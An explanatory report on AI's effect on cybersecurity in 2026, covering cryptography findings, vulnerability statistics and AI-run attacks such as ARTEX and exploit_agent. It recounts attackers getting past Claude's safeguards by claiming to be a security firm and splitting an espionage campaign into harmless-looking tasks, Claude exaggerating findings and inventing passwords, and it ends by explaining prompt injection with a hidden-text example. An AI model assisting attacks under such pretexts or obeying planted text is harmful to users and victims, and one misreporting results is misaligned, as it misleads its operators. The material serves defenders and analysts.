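On November 30, 2026, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside experts, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic had found a new method for attacking some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards that are already in use and are meant to resist quantum computers. The method needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, and at the sizes people use it takes vastly more computation than older attacks. Its importance is theoretical, in that it shows larger keys add less protection against quantum computers than experts had believed. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the standards are not broken.

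Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to move immediately to such post-quantum standards. The agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and have not named the affected schemes.

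Outside experts have tried to work out which schemes these are. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer whom Tsai quotes, thinks the most common elliptic-curve schemes, a widely used type of public-key cryptography, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA's warning mentions no advance in building quantum computers. Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, which received a confidential briefing, advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, an older public-key scheme, are affected. Valsorda's conclusion is an inference, and Prince may simply be cautious. The existence of a weakness is better established, since British officials have also confirmed an undisclosed discovery. The amount of computing power an attack would need, which determines who could carry it out, is still secret.

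### Why a broken scheme is hard to replace

HAWK's designers could withdraw it in a day because nobody depended on it, but a scheme in use is much harder to remove. The maker of a faulty program can usually patch it without changing anything else, whereas replacing a cryptographic scheme requires many parties to change their systems. If a bank switches its website to a new scheme, customers whose browsers don't support it can't connect, but if the bank keeps the old scheme for them, their connections remain exposed. Similarly, a device that accepts updates signed with the old scheme will also accept forged ones until someone changes the device.

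Organisations often don't know where they use a particular cryptographic scheme. It may be in web servers, payment terminals, door locks or a component from a supplier that no longer exists. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA wants operators to start with an inventory and decide what to do about equipment they can't patch. Some of that equipment will stay in service for many years.

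New schemes also can't protect messages that attackers have already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they can break the encryption. A company can patch a server to stop future attacks through a flaw, but it can't re-encrypt the copies that attackers already hold.

The time to protection is therefore likely to be years. A US executive order earlier in 2026 moved federal agencies' deadline for finishing the change from 2035 to 2030, and Google is aiming for 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to convert their systems in the first half of 2027. In the race model, if both sides find flaws ten times faster than at the start, extending the time to protection from three months to four years raises the attackers' chance from 29% to 89%.

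Replacements already exist because NIST, worried about quantum computers, started preparing them about a decade ago. CIRG advises organisations to keep moving to them despite the new lattice results, since a quantum computer could break the older schemes more easily. It also recommends combining two schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, and building systems that can switch schemes quickly.

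## Statistics on disclosed and exploited flaws

Public records give some idea of whether defenders or attackers have gained more from AI so far. The CVE register shows when a flaw became public, whose product it affects and often who found it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the security company VulnCheck keep catalogues of flaws that attackers have used against real victims. These records leave out flaws that attackers still keep secret and don't show which users have installed a fix.

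### Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview for defence before attackers have a similarly capable model. Anthropic announced the programme on April 7, 2026, with 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself. They could search their own software and open-source software for flaws, and many had started several weeks earlier. More than 40 unnamed organisations also got access. IBM joined in May. In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, adding industries such as power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

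In the first month, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. By October, Anthropic put the total at 129,000 or more verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic considers this an undercount because only some partners provided survey data.

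Outsiders can't check most of these findings, since software makers usually keep a flaw secret until they have a patch. Patrick Garrity's critical *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) counts 442 public CVEs credited to Anthropic as of November 9, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026. It also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet assessed the other nine.

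The totals of 129,000 and 442 differ so much partly because they measure different things. A company that finds a flaw in its own product is likely to credit its own staff, and a flaw in its internal systems may never get a CVE. Many other flaws have not yet been fixed. The number of CVEs credited to Anthropic is therefore a poor measure of what the programme achieved. A better measure is how the partners' disclosures changed compared with those of firms without access.

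### Firms with and without early access

Mosk made this comparison using a method called difference in differences. It takes the change at firms that got access and removes the change at firms that did not, so anything that affected both groups equally drops out. The 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) disclosed an average of 29.2 flaws each per month before access and 115.5 afterwards. The 267 Chinese firms in the comparison group disclosed 157.2 per month in total before the launch and 192.7 afterwards. Because the groups differ so much in size, the comparison uses growth rates:

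**(115.5 ÷ 29.2) ÷ (192.7 ÷ 157.2) = 3.96 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 3.2**

The Glasswing firms therefore disclosed about 3.2 times as many flaws as they would have if their disclosures had grown at the Chinese rate. Google and Microsoft dominate this simple calculation because they disclose so many flaws. Mosk's main estimate, which weights each firm's growth more equally, is an increase of about 120%.

The study uses Chinese firms as the comparison because Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control from all its models, so none of them could gain access later, while many other firms may have done so in June. Chinese firms also make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems. Because they have their own AI tools, the study measures the benefit of Mythos Preview over other AI tools, which is smaller than its benefit over having no AI.

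| Outcome at Glasswing firms | Before access | Estimated effect of access | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed, per firm and month | 29.2 | +120% | Chinese firms |
| High-impact flaws, per firm and month | 14.5 | +150% | Chinese firms |
| Time to fix flaws reported through an outside programme | About 110 days | No slowdown detected | Other non-Chinese firms |
| Share of flaws exploited within a month of disclosure | 1.4% | −0.9 percentage points | Chinese firms |
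| Share of flaws exploited before or on the day of disclosure | 1.2% | −0.8 percentage points | Chinese firms |
| Number of flaws exploited within three months | About 6.5 per month for all 13 firms | No detectable change | 26 large non-Chinese firms |

"High-impact" here means that a flaw could do more damage than the median flaw. The increase also included flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, so the model was finding more than the memory errors that AI is best at finding.

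The timing suggests that the firms were not releasing old reports they had kept back. A software maker reserves a CVE number when it accepts or confirms a flaw, and publishes the entry later. The median gap between reservation and publication fell from 75 days to 22, while the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change. Flaws credited to the firms' own teams rose from about four per firm per month to 32, which is the most direct evidence that access to the model produced new discoveries.

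Researchers outside the companies, who often earn rewards for reporting flaws, shifted their work to other software. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws in that code after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They were as likely as before to report a flaw in a given month. Some of the benefit may therefore have reached firms without access, although part of the decline in reports on Glasswing firms' code may reflect a gradual shift that began in 2025.

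### How firm the result is

Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners, and they are much larger than most Chinese firms. China also regulates disclosure more tightly, requiring companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days. If the authorities had started holding back more flaws after the launch, the comparison would overstate the Glasswing firms' growth. Mosk found no sign of this. Chinese firms published 62 of their own flaws a month after the launch, up from 46 before it. As a further check, Mosk reran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect.

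Two other checks give smaller estimates of the increase. The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 40% relative to those of 26 large non-Chinese firms, though this estimate is less certain. That comparison had to end in May, before the June expansion and the largest increases in disclosures. Chinese firms also lacked Anthropic's public models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two months before Glasswing. When Mosk separates the effect of the public models from that of Mythos Preview, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview falls from 120% to about 63%.

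The result on repair times covers only flaws that firms have fixed and disclosed. Mosk's main estimate amounts to about 470 extra disclosures a month for all 13 firms, far fewer than the 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic's partners found in one month. Slow repair may be delaying disclosure of the rest. By late May, maintainers of open-source software had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

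### Why the share fell but the number did not

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall without a drop in attacks. From January 2024 to March 2026, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of these within three months, or 1.9%. If disclosures rise by two thirds and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 1.1%. Mosk concludes that the extra disclosures lowered the share in this way, because attackers were not using most of the added flaws.

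The fall in the share of zero-days needs the same caution, because more searching lowers that share even if it prevents no attacks. Companies often learn of a zero-day when someone detects an attack, whereas the flaws they find by searching their code are usually not being exploited yet. If the firms were finding flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, the number of zero-days should eventually fall too. That number has not fallen yet, but the firms average only about four zero-days a month, and attackers had probably prepared many of the 2026 ones before the launch.

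Mosk treats the fall in the share as only suggestive because there are so few cases. The estimate for the number of flaws exploited within three months is consistent with anything from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of almost 40%.

Some attacks also come to light too late for such a study. Broadcom, a Glasswing partner, owns VMware, whose vCenter software manages virtual computers. In November, Markovic (2026) reported in *VMware vCenter zero-day exploited for months before patch (CVE-2026-123890)* that suspected Chinese spies had exploited a flaw in vCenter for months. Even with early access to the model, Broadcom evidently did not fix every flaw before attackers could use it.

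### Google's counts for all software

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers all software makers. The number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). The average number of flaws exploited per month rose by two thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6.

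A few companies account for much of the rise in disclosures. According to Mosk's figures, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose from about 340 a month before the launch to about 1,900 between June and September. Those of Oracle, which was not a launch partner, rose from 28 to 719. Together, these increases equal roughly two fifths of the rise Google counted.

Disclosures were already growing before the launch. In the first three months of 2026, submissions to the US government's vulnerability database were a third higher than a year earlier. According to Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, the CVE Program has also allowed more organisations to register flaws, which raises the total even if nobody finds more. The tracker therefore never divides the number of exploited flaws by the number disclosed. Growth has nonetheless accelerated since Google's report. Two totals in Mosk's paper imply about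 15,500 new CVEs in October.

Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from a monthly average of eight in 2025 and 11 earlier in 2026 (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). One month is too short to establish a trend. Google attributes most of the overall growth in exploitation to n-days, which are flaws that have already been disclosed. It thinks AI may be helping attackers compare patches with older code, but it has not measured how often attackers use AI this way.

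Google's figures only partly support this emphasis on n-days. Its annual report counted 90 zero-days in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026). If both reports use the same definitions, the other 37 exploited flaws were n-days, or about three a month. In 2026, n-days rose to between five and seven a month, depending on whether the average of 11 zero-days includes August. N-days therefore grew faster in percentage terms, but the number of zero-days rose by at least as much.

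Other organisations get very different totals. Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues, shows 674 new listings in the same eight months. The security company Rapid7 counted only 40 exploited flaws in its mid-2026 report, slightly fewer than a year earlier, although high-severity disclosures had doubled, according to Cyber Daily. The totals depend on what evidence of an attack each organisation requires and whether it dates a flaw by the first attack or by its entry in a catalogue. Google's trend is therefore more informative than its total, although the trend can also be disputed.

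### A flaw that an AI agent found

Google's report includes a case in which attackers exploited a flaw that AI had discovered. Hacktron AI, an autonomous research agent, found CVE-2026-1731 in BeyondTrust software that technicians use to control computers remotely. The flaw let an outsider run commands without logging in. Within four days of its disclosure in early 2026, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and within seven days five more groups were too. The attackers gained wider permissions, stole data and installed further malware, including programs that mine cryptocurrency.

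The case shows how little time a disclosure can leave users to install a patch. It does not show that the attackers used AI, or that they would never have found the flaw themselves. Google considers such cases an early indicator, and so far they are rare. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck found in July that attackers had exploited about 1% of AI-discovered flaws. According to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*, VulnCheck found these flaws no more or less likely to be exploited than others.

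The rate is even lower for flaws credited to Anthropic. Of the 442 that VulnCheck counted, two (0.45%) had been exploited by November. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be 1% as well. Both percentages may rise, because evidence of an attack often appears long after disclosure. The main AI search tools were also available for only part of the period, a caveat The Next Web attributes to Garrity.

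### Whether Mosk and Google disagree

Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws, while Google found a large rise. Both results can be true because Mosk compares firms with and without early access, whereas Google counts exploited flaws across all firms. If attackers started exploiting twice as many flaws in every company's products, Google's total would double, but Mosk's method would subtract the increase at firms without access and find that access had no effect.

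The periods also differ. Mosk's comparison of the numbers of exploited flaws covers flaws published up to May 2026, so it misses the August jump in zero-days. It covers the products of only 39 companies, while Google's total includes thousands of others, many of which have far less money for security.

Together, the two studies suggest that early access helped some large companies find more flaws without a noticeable rise in attacks on their products, while attacks on software as a whole increased. They don't show how much of that increase AI caused. Google has no comparison group of attackers without AI, and exploitation could also have risen because more criminals were active or more people were looking for signs of attack.

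### Time from disclosure to attack

Published figures for how quickly attackers exploit a flaw range from days to most of a year. *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old* (Heaton, 2026) calculates a median of 242 days from a flaw's publication to its listing as exploited in CISA's catalogue. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Rapid7's figures for the third quarter of 2026. *What 500,000 servers saw* (CrowdSec, 2026) uses data from attack sensors on working servers.

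| Source | Flaws covered | Exploited within a week | Exploited within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaton | 1,732 flaws in CISA's catalogue | 25% | 32% |
| CrowdSec | 332 exploited flaws, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 63% | 85% |
| Pogorelec, on Rapid7 | Exploited flaws, third quarter of 2026 | 71% | Not given |

The age of the flaws explains much of the difference. In Heaton's data, 45% of flaws took more than a year to be listed. A study of flaws published in the past few months can't contain such long delays, because not enough time has passed. Leaving out Heaton's slowest 45% lowers the median from 242 days to between 8 and 30, even though attackers are no faster.

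The measured time from disclosure to exploitation also depends on which dates are used. CISA only started its catalogue in November 2021, so a flaw published in 2017 has a gap of at least four years even if attackers used it immediately. CrowdSec instead records the first attack its sensors detect. Some products also have better monitoring than others. Mosk found that the median time to the first public evidence of exploitation was zero days for Glasswing firms' products and 175 days for Chinese ones. The Chinese cases mostly involved routers and cameras, where attacks take longer to discover.

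A fall in the median from one report to the next is therefore weak evidence that AI has made attackers faster. A fair test would follow similar flaws from different years for the same length of time and date the attacks the same way. Mosk could not yet run this test for the Glasswing firms because attackers had begun exploiting only five of the firms' newly disclosed flaws within 90 days of disclosure.

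The speed at which exploit programs appear online is an even less reliable guide. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, patched two flaws on October 21, people published hundreds of supposed exploits within days. According to Otto, most did not work and were probably AI-generated. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers, who review such programs, found that AI-made fakes are now common for well-known flaws. The most common reason they reject a submission is that it contains no exploit.

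### Time to write and install patches

Reported patching times differ partly because they measure different stages. Before they had Mythos Preview, the Glasswing firms typically took about 110 days to fix a flaw reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to software makers. Makers of Linux distributions, the packaged versions of Linux that people install, released fixes for the Glasswing firms' flaws a median of one day after publication. Organisations take much longer to install fixes, and Verizon reports a median of 43 days for a complete repair.

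Average patch times can also leave out the slowest cases, because a flaw isn't counted until someone fixes it. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but most of those it had reported still had no known patch. Among flaws that get fixed, a few slow repairs can pull the mean far above the median. Mosk cites a study in which flaws that attackers were already using stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days after detection but a mean of 34.

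Despite these differences, installation is clearly too slow for the flaws that attackers choose. In CrowdSec's data, attacks on 85% of the exploited flaws had begun within 30 days, well before the median organisation in Verizon's data finishes patching. Attackers use only about one in a hundred flaws, so organisations can reduce the danger by first patching the ones attackers are likely to use. Identifying those is harder when more than 10,000 new flaws appear every month. Mosk found that a widely used system for predicting exploitation rated the Glasswing firms' additional flaws as just as dangerous as earlier ones, even though attackers had not used more of them.

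## Documented attacks that used AI

Reports on individual attacks sometimes show whether the attackers used AI, which counts of exploited flaws seldom do. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger that Miessler announced in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), lists 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to November 17, 2026. AI ran the attack on its own in 25 of them, ran part of it in 67, and assisted a person in the other 197.

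### How to read the ledger

Each entry has a grade for the strength of the evidence that the attackers used AI:

| Grade | Entries | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 146 | The victim, a government, the model's provider or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI, and has evidence such as recovered prompts, a recording or malware that calls a language model. |
| Strong | 110 | A credible security firm or agency infers the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code. |
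| Suspected | 33 | The use of AI is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim. |

An entry can be graded "confirmed" even if the attack failed or would have succeeded without AI. One confirmed entry, from April 2024, is only an attempt to deceive staff at LastPass, a password-manager company, by imitating the chief executive's voice.

The number of entries in the ledger rose from 27 in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. Some of this growth may reflect greater interest in the subject, since the ledger counts published reports and misses attacks that nobody noticed or wrote about. The entries range in size from a fraud against a single family to a campaign against hundreds of companies.

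The kind of attack has also changed. All five entries for 2023 involve imitated voices or faces. AI ran at least part of the attack in none of the 2024 entries, 16% of the 2025 entries and 45% of the 2026 entries. This trend is probably real, because AI agents' test results improved similarly over the same period. But journalists and security companies may be keener to publish stories about autonomous attacks, which would make the increase look larger than it is.

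Only 57 of the 289 entries have two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have one, and 31 are known only through an incident database. This matters because every kind of publisher has a limited view. A model's provider can read only the prompts that attackers send through its own service. A security company can examine the commands and files on a victim's machines but usually finds no prompts, so it often has to infer that AI produced what it found. It also sells protection against the attacks it describes. Governments have less commercial interest in the attacks, but they publish few details.

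### A fraud and an espionage campaign

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, joined a video call with deepfakes, or AI-generated imitations, of the company's finance chief and several colleagues. Believing they were real, the employee made 15 transfers worth about $25 million to the criminals' accounts. The criminals used AI to generate the faces and voices, but they chose the victim, gave the instructions and collected the money themselves. A rule that staff must confirm large payments through a separate channel might have stopped them, but no software patch could have, because they did not need to exploit a flaw in Arup's computers.

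In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had run the campaign using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The operators told the model that it was working for a legitimate security firm, and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then explored networks, tested flaws, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made four to six important decisions per target. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

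Outside researchers criticised the report because Anthropic did not publish technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could have used to look for the same attackers. Some also doubted the estimate of 80% to 90% and suspected Anthropic of advertising its model's abilities. Anthropic had the prompts and replies, which are direct evidence that the group used Claude. The percentage is much weaker evidence because it depends on how one counts work. For example, an agent may issue thousands of routine commands while a person makes the one decision that gets the group into the network.

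### An exploit that AI probably helped to write

The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that hackers mostly use language models as other people do, for research and for solving technical problems. It also describes more specialised uses. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for those flaws. Malware used against Ukraine contained AI-generated filler code to disguise its purpose. In one program, this code checked the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 places. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, sent descriptions of the phone's screen to one of Google's models, which chose where to tap.

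The same edition describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes attackers developed with AI. Criminal groups had planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit let an attacker with a valid password skip two-factor authentication in a popular open-source, web-based tool for administering computers. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

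Google did not have the prompts, so it inferred AI's role from the exploit's code. The code contained long, textbook-style explanations, neat help menus and a severity score that an AI model had apparently made up. Based on these features, Google has high confidence that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. It does not believe the model was its own Gemini.

The clues are better evidence that AI wrote the attack program than that it found the flaw. A person could have discovered the flaw and then asked a model to write the program. Google's argument for AI discovery is that the flaw was in the targeted software's logic, where the developer had built in an exception that contradicted the rule requiring a second proof. Fuzzers tend to miss such mistakes, while language models are increasingly able to compare what code does with what its author intended. AI discovery is therefore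 plausible, but human researchers also find logic flaws.

### A system that turns patches into attacks

According to Otto, a later edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) describes what Google's analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end without human involvement. The analysts named the system "exploit_agent". It monitors widely used software for patches, compares the code before and after each patch, identifies the flaw it repairs, writes an exploit and runs it against targets. The system combines several agents and uses leading commercial models as well as models on the attackers' own computers.

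*Google a repéré des pirates* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Google found the tool on a server that the attackers had left unprotected. Victim data on the server suggested that the attackers were mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google describes the attackers as Russian-speaking because comments in the code were in Russian, but it has not named a group or a state. Other scripts on the server guessed passwords, explored internal networks and installed hidden access programs on victims' web servers. One script deleted rival attackers' access programs.

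The discovery is unusually good evidence of how the attackers worked because Google had their code and didn't have to guess from its effects. The system exploits n-days, so a website that installed the patch before the system finished its exploit would have been safe from that attack.

### ARTEX and similar frameworks

Most attackers can download an agentic offensive framework instead of building such a system. ARTEX, the best known, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 as a tool for authorised security testing. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) traces malicious use back to at least August. An operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and specialised agents turn it into commands and carry them out. ARTEX has no model of its own and can connect to many, including Claude, GPT and Kimi. Cheap DeepSeek models were the most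 common on the attackers' installations that researchers examined, and they showed no observable resistance to requests presented as security testing.

Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (2026) reports that ARTEX's developer withdrew the tool on October 8 and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages visible on the internet between June and late November, 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and authorised testers, so the count is not the number of attackers.

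The following campaigns used ARTEX or similar AI agents. Forlini (2026) describes the first in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, and The Hacker News (2026) describes the last in *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*. The Hacker News and the FBI describe the others.

| Campaign | Investigator or source | Targets tried | Known result |
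|---|---|---|---|
| Company websites, from September 25 | Security researchers, through Reuters | More than 1,200 | About 100 companies breached, including Deere and Cummins |
| Customers of ConnectWise, whose products include cloud backup | Microsoft | More than 2,250 cloud tenants | Access to some customers' systems |
| Vapor Panda, a group based in China | CrowdStrike | More than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries | Malware at nine |
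| South Korean financial institutions | FBI | Not given | Theft of data on about 67,000 people |
| An internet provider | Microsoft | One | Theft of subscriber records; hidden access programs on three servers |

In the ConnectWise case, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state took over identities that ConnectWise's software used to connect to its customers' systems. This let the group exploit the customers' trust in their supplier. In several of the attacks, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

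Readers can easily mistake the number of tenants attackers tried to access for the number they breached. One copy of the FBI's alert states that the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint published six days later, instead refers to "attempted sign-ins", which agrees with Microsoft's account. Attempts can far outnumber successes. Vapor Panda planted malware at fewer than 5% of its targets, and the campaign against company websites succeeded about 8% of the time.

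### Warnings from governments

Government agencies began warning about agentic offensive frameworks as a class in late November. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), which the US agency issued on December 1, names ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. The agency does not separate attempts from successful intrusions, and a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected, according to *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026).

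On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of campaigns around the world since at least October, with government and law enforcement among the targets. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI in general. The FBI published network addresses and other signs that defenders can look for. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) points out that the FBI did not name any victims or culprits or announce any arrests.

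The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports the country's first five confirmed attacks with AI agents, four of which succeeded. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption. These numbers don't show how often such attacks succeed, because the victims came forward voluntarily and a company that blocks an attack may never report it or learn that AI was involved. The Swiss agency also said in its first notice that the agents got in every time, and it has not explained the change.

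Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Italy's response team itself observed AI agents breaking into many systems within a few hours. Several countries agree, so it is unlikely that one company's marketing created the alarm. But the agencies cite the same reports from Google and Microsoft, so their warnings are not fully independent.

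Even as AI attacks increase, a given failure may have another cause. The FBI issued its first ARTEX alert during the November outages, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking the two.

### How much people still do

Google's account of an attack with no human involvement seems to conflict with reports on the FBI's warning. The Hacker News writes that people still direct the campaigns and, in the cases documented so far, chose the targets and supervised the agents. The FBI's own wording is less definite. Its November alert describes ARTEX as needing "minimal human interaction beyond initial objective setting", and its December notice calls the attacks "largely automated". In *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, Constantin (2026) takes the notice to mean that the tools automate every step.

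The accounts differ partly because they count different things as human involvement. Someone had to build exploit_agent, pay for its models and enter the access keys, and a configuration file on the server had instructions for where to put them. Google means that the system then went from patch to intrusion without waiting for a person. According to Forlini, the attacker behind the September campaign also started the agents and then had no further work to do. If choosing the goal counts as direction, a person directed both attacks.

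It is also hard to tell from a victim's computers whether a person or the AI made each decision. Microsoft traced the intrusion at the internet provider to a server running CyberStrikeAI, another framework, and saw the attacker respond to failed logins by changing accounts, settings and routes, as agents do. But it said the evidence did not show how the operator and the AI had divided the work. Similarly, exploit_agent's code shows that the system could run unattended, but not whether anyone intervened in a particular attack.

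How much of a person's time each attack takes matters more to victims than exactly when attacks become fully automated. If an intrusion takes an hour of an operator's attention, someone working 40 hours a week can run 40 intrusions a week. If each takes only six minutes, the same person can run 400, a tenfold increase with a person still directing every attack. Full automation removes the limit on the operator's time, leaving money, computing power and the number of reachable targets as the main limits.

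### How much speed alone matters

CISA says that AI hacking frameworks change only the speed and scale of attacks, not the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, finds the same message in alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany. The British agency also lists old weaknesses, such as passwords left in published code and systems that do not ask for a password. The established defences still work, but many of them assume that defenders have time to act.

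The attacker at the internet provider used techniques that Microsoft called "largely familiar". The attacker was reading subscriber records about seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered, and took 13 minutes to plant access programs on three more servers. A company whose staff need two hours to notice an alarm, investigate it and disconnect the affected machine could stop an intruder who needs two days to reach the customer records. Against an attack as fast as this one, the same response would limit the later damage but not prevent the theft.

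Fast attacks can be easier to notice. ARTEX produces bursts of traffic that may set off alarms, although the Italian team found that each action by itself can look like normal use. The FBI therefore recommends that systems cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected machines automatically, and that staff review the response afterwards. An automatic response to a false alarm could cause an outage. CISA advises organisations to approve and test such measures in advance.

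Speed also matters before an intrusion, when attackers turn a patch into an exploit. Suppose this takes them ten days. An organisation that needs 43 days to install the patch, the median in Verizon's study, is exposed for 33 days, while one that patches within a week is not exposed. If a system like exploit_agent shortens the attackers' work to one day, the slower organisation's exposure rises by about a quarter, to 42 days, and the faster one is now exposed for up to six days. Faster exploits therefore weaken the protection that careful organisations used to get from patching quickly.

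The number of attacks is a greater threat to slow organisations, many of which had avoided a breach only because nobody had tried to break in. Trying has become cheap. In the September campaign, the attacker spent about $5,000 on using models, or roughly $4 per website and $50 per successful breach. These figures exclude the attacker's preparation and the work of turning access into money, which may now cost more than the break-in. They are also based on the researchers' estimate for one campaign, and less successful campaigns probably attract less attention.

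CISA's statement is about frameworks that exploit weaknesses defenders already know how to fix. The zero-day exploit from May, however, used a flaw that had no patch when the criminals planned their attack. If attackers start regularly using AI to find such flaws, even an organisation that installs every patch on the day of release will have to rely on limiting what an intruder can reach.

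## Attacks on AI systems themselves

The attackers who used ARTEX turned AI agents against other people's computers. Companies that put agents into their own products and offices also give attackers a new way in, because anyone who can get text in front of an agent can try to give it orders. Ordinary software can keep orders and data apart. For example, a shop's website can send its database a lookup command and the customer's name separately, so the database never treats the customer's input as a command. A language model, by contrast, reads its developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text, and only its training leads it to treat them differently.

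### Prompt injection

Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page about a walking route. The model issues a command to fetch the page, and the harness adds the page's text to everything the model has read so far. The page's owner has included a line, hidden in white text on a white background, telling assistants to end their summary with a joke about sheep. Unless the model resists this injection, it will add the joke to its description of the route. If the hidden line had asked for the user's recent emails instead, and the assistant had access to the mailbox, following it would have leaked private data.

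The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection and may never see the planted text, whereas in a jailbreak the user tries to get the model to break its rules.

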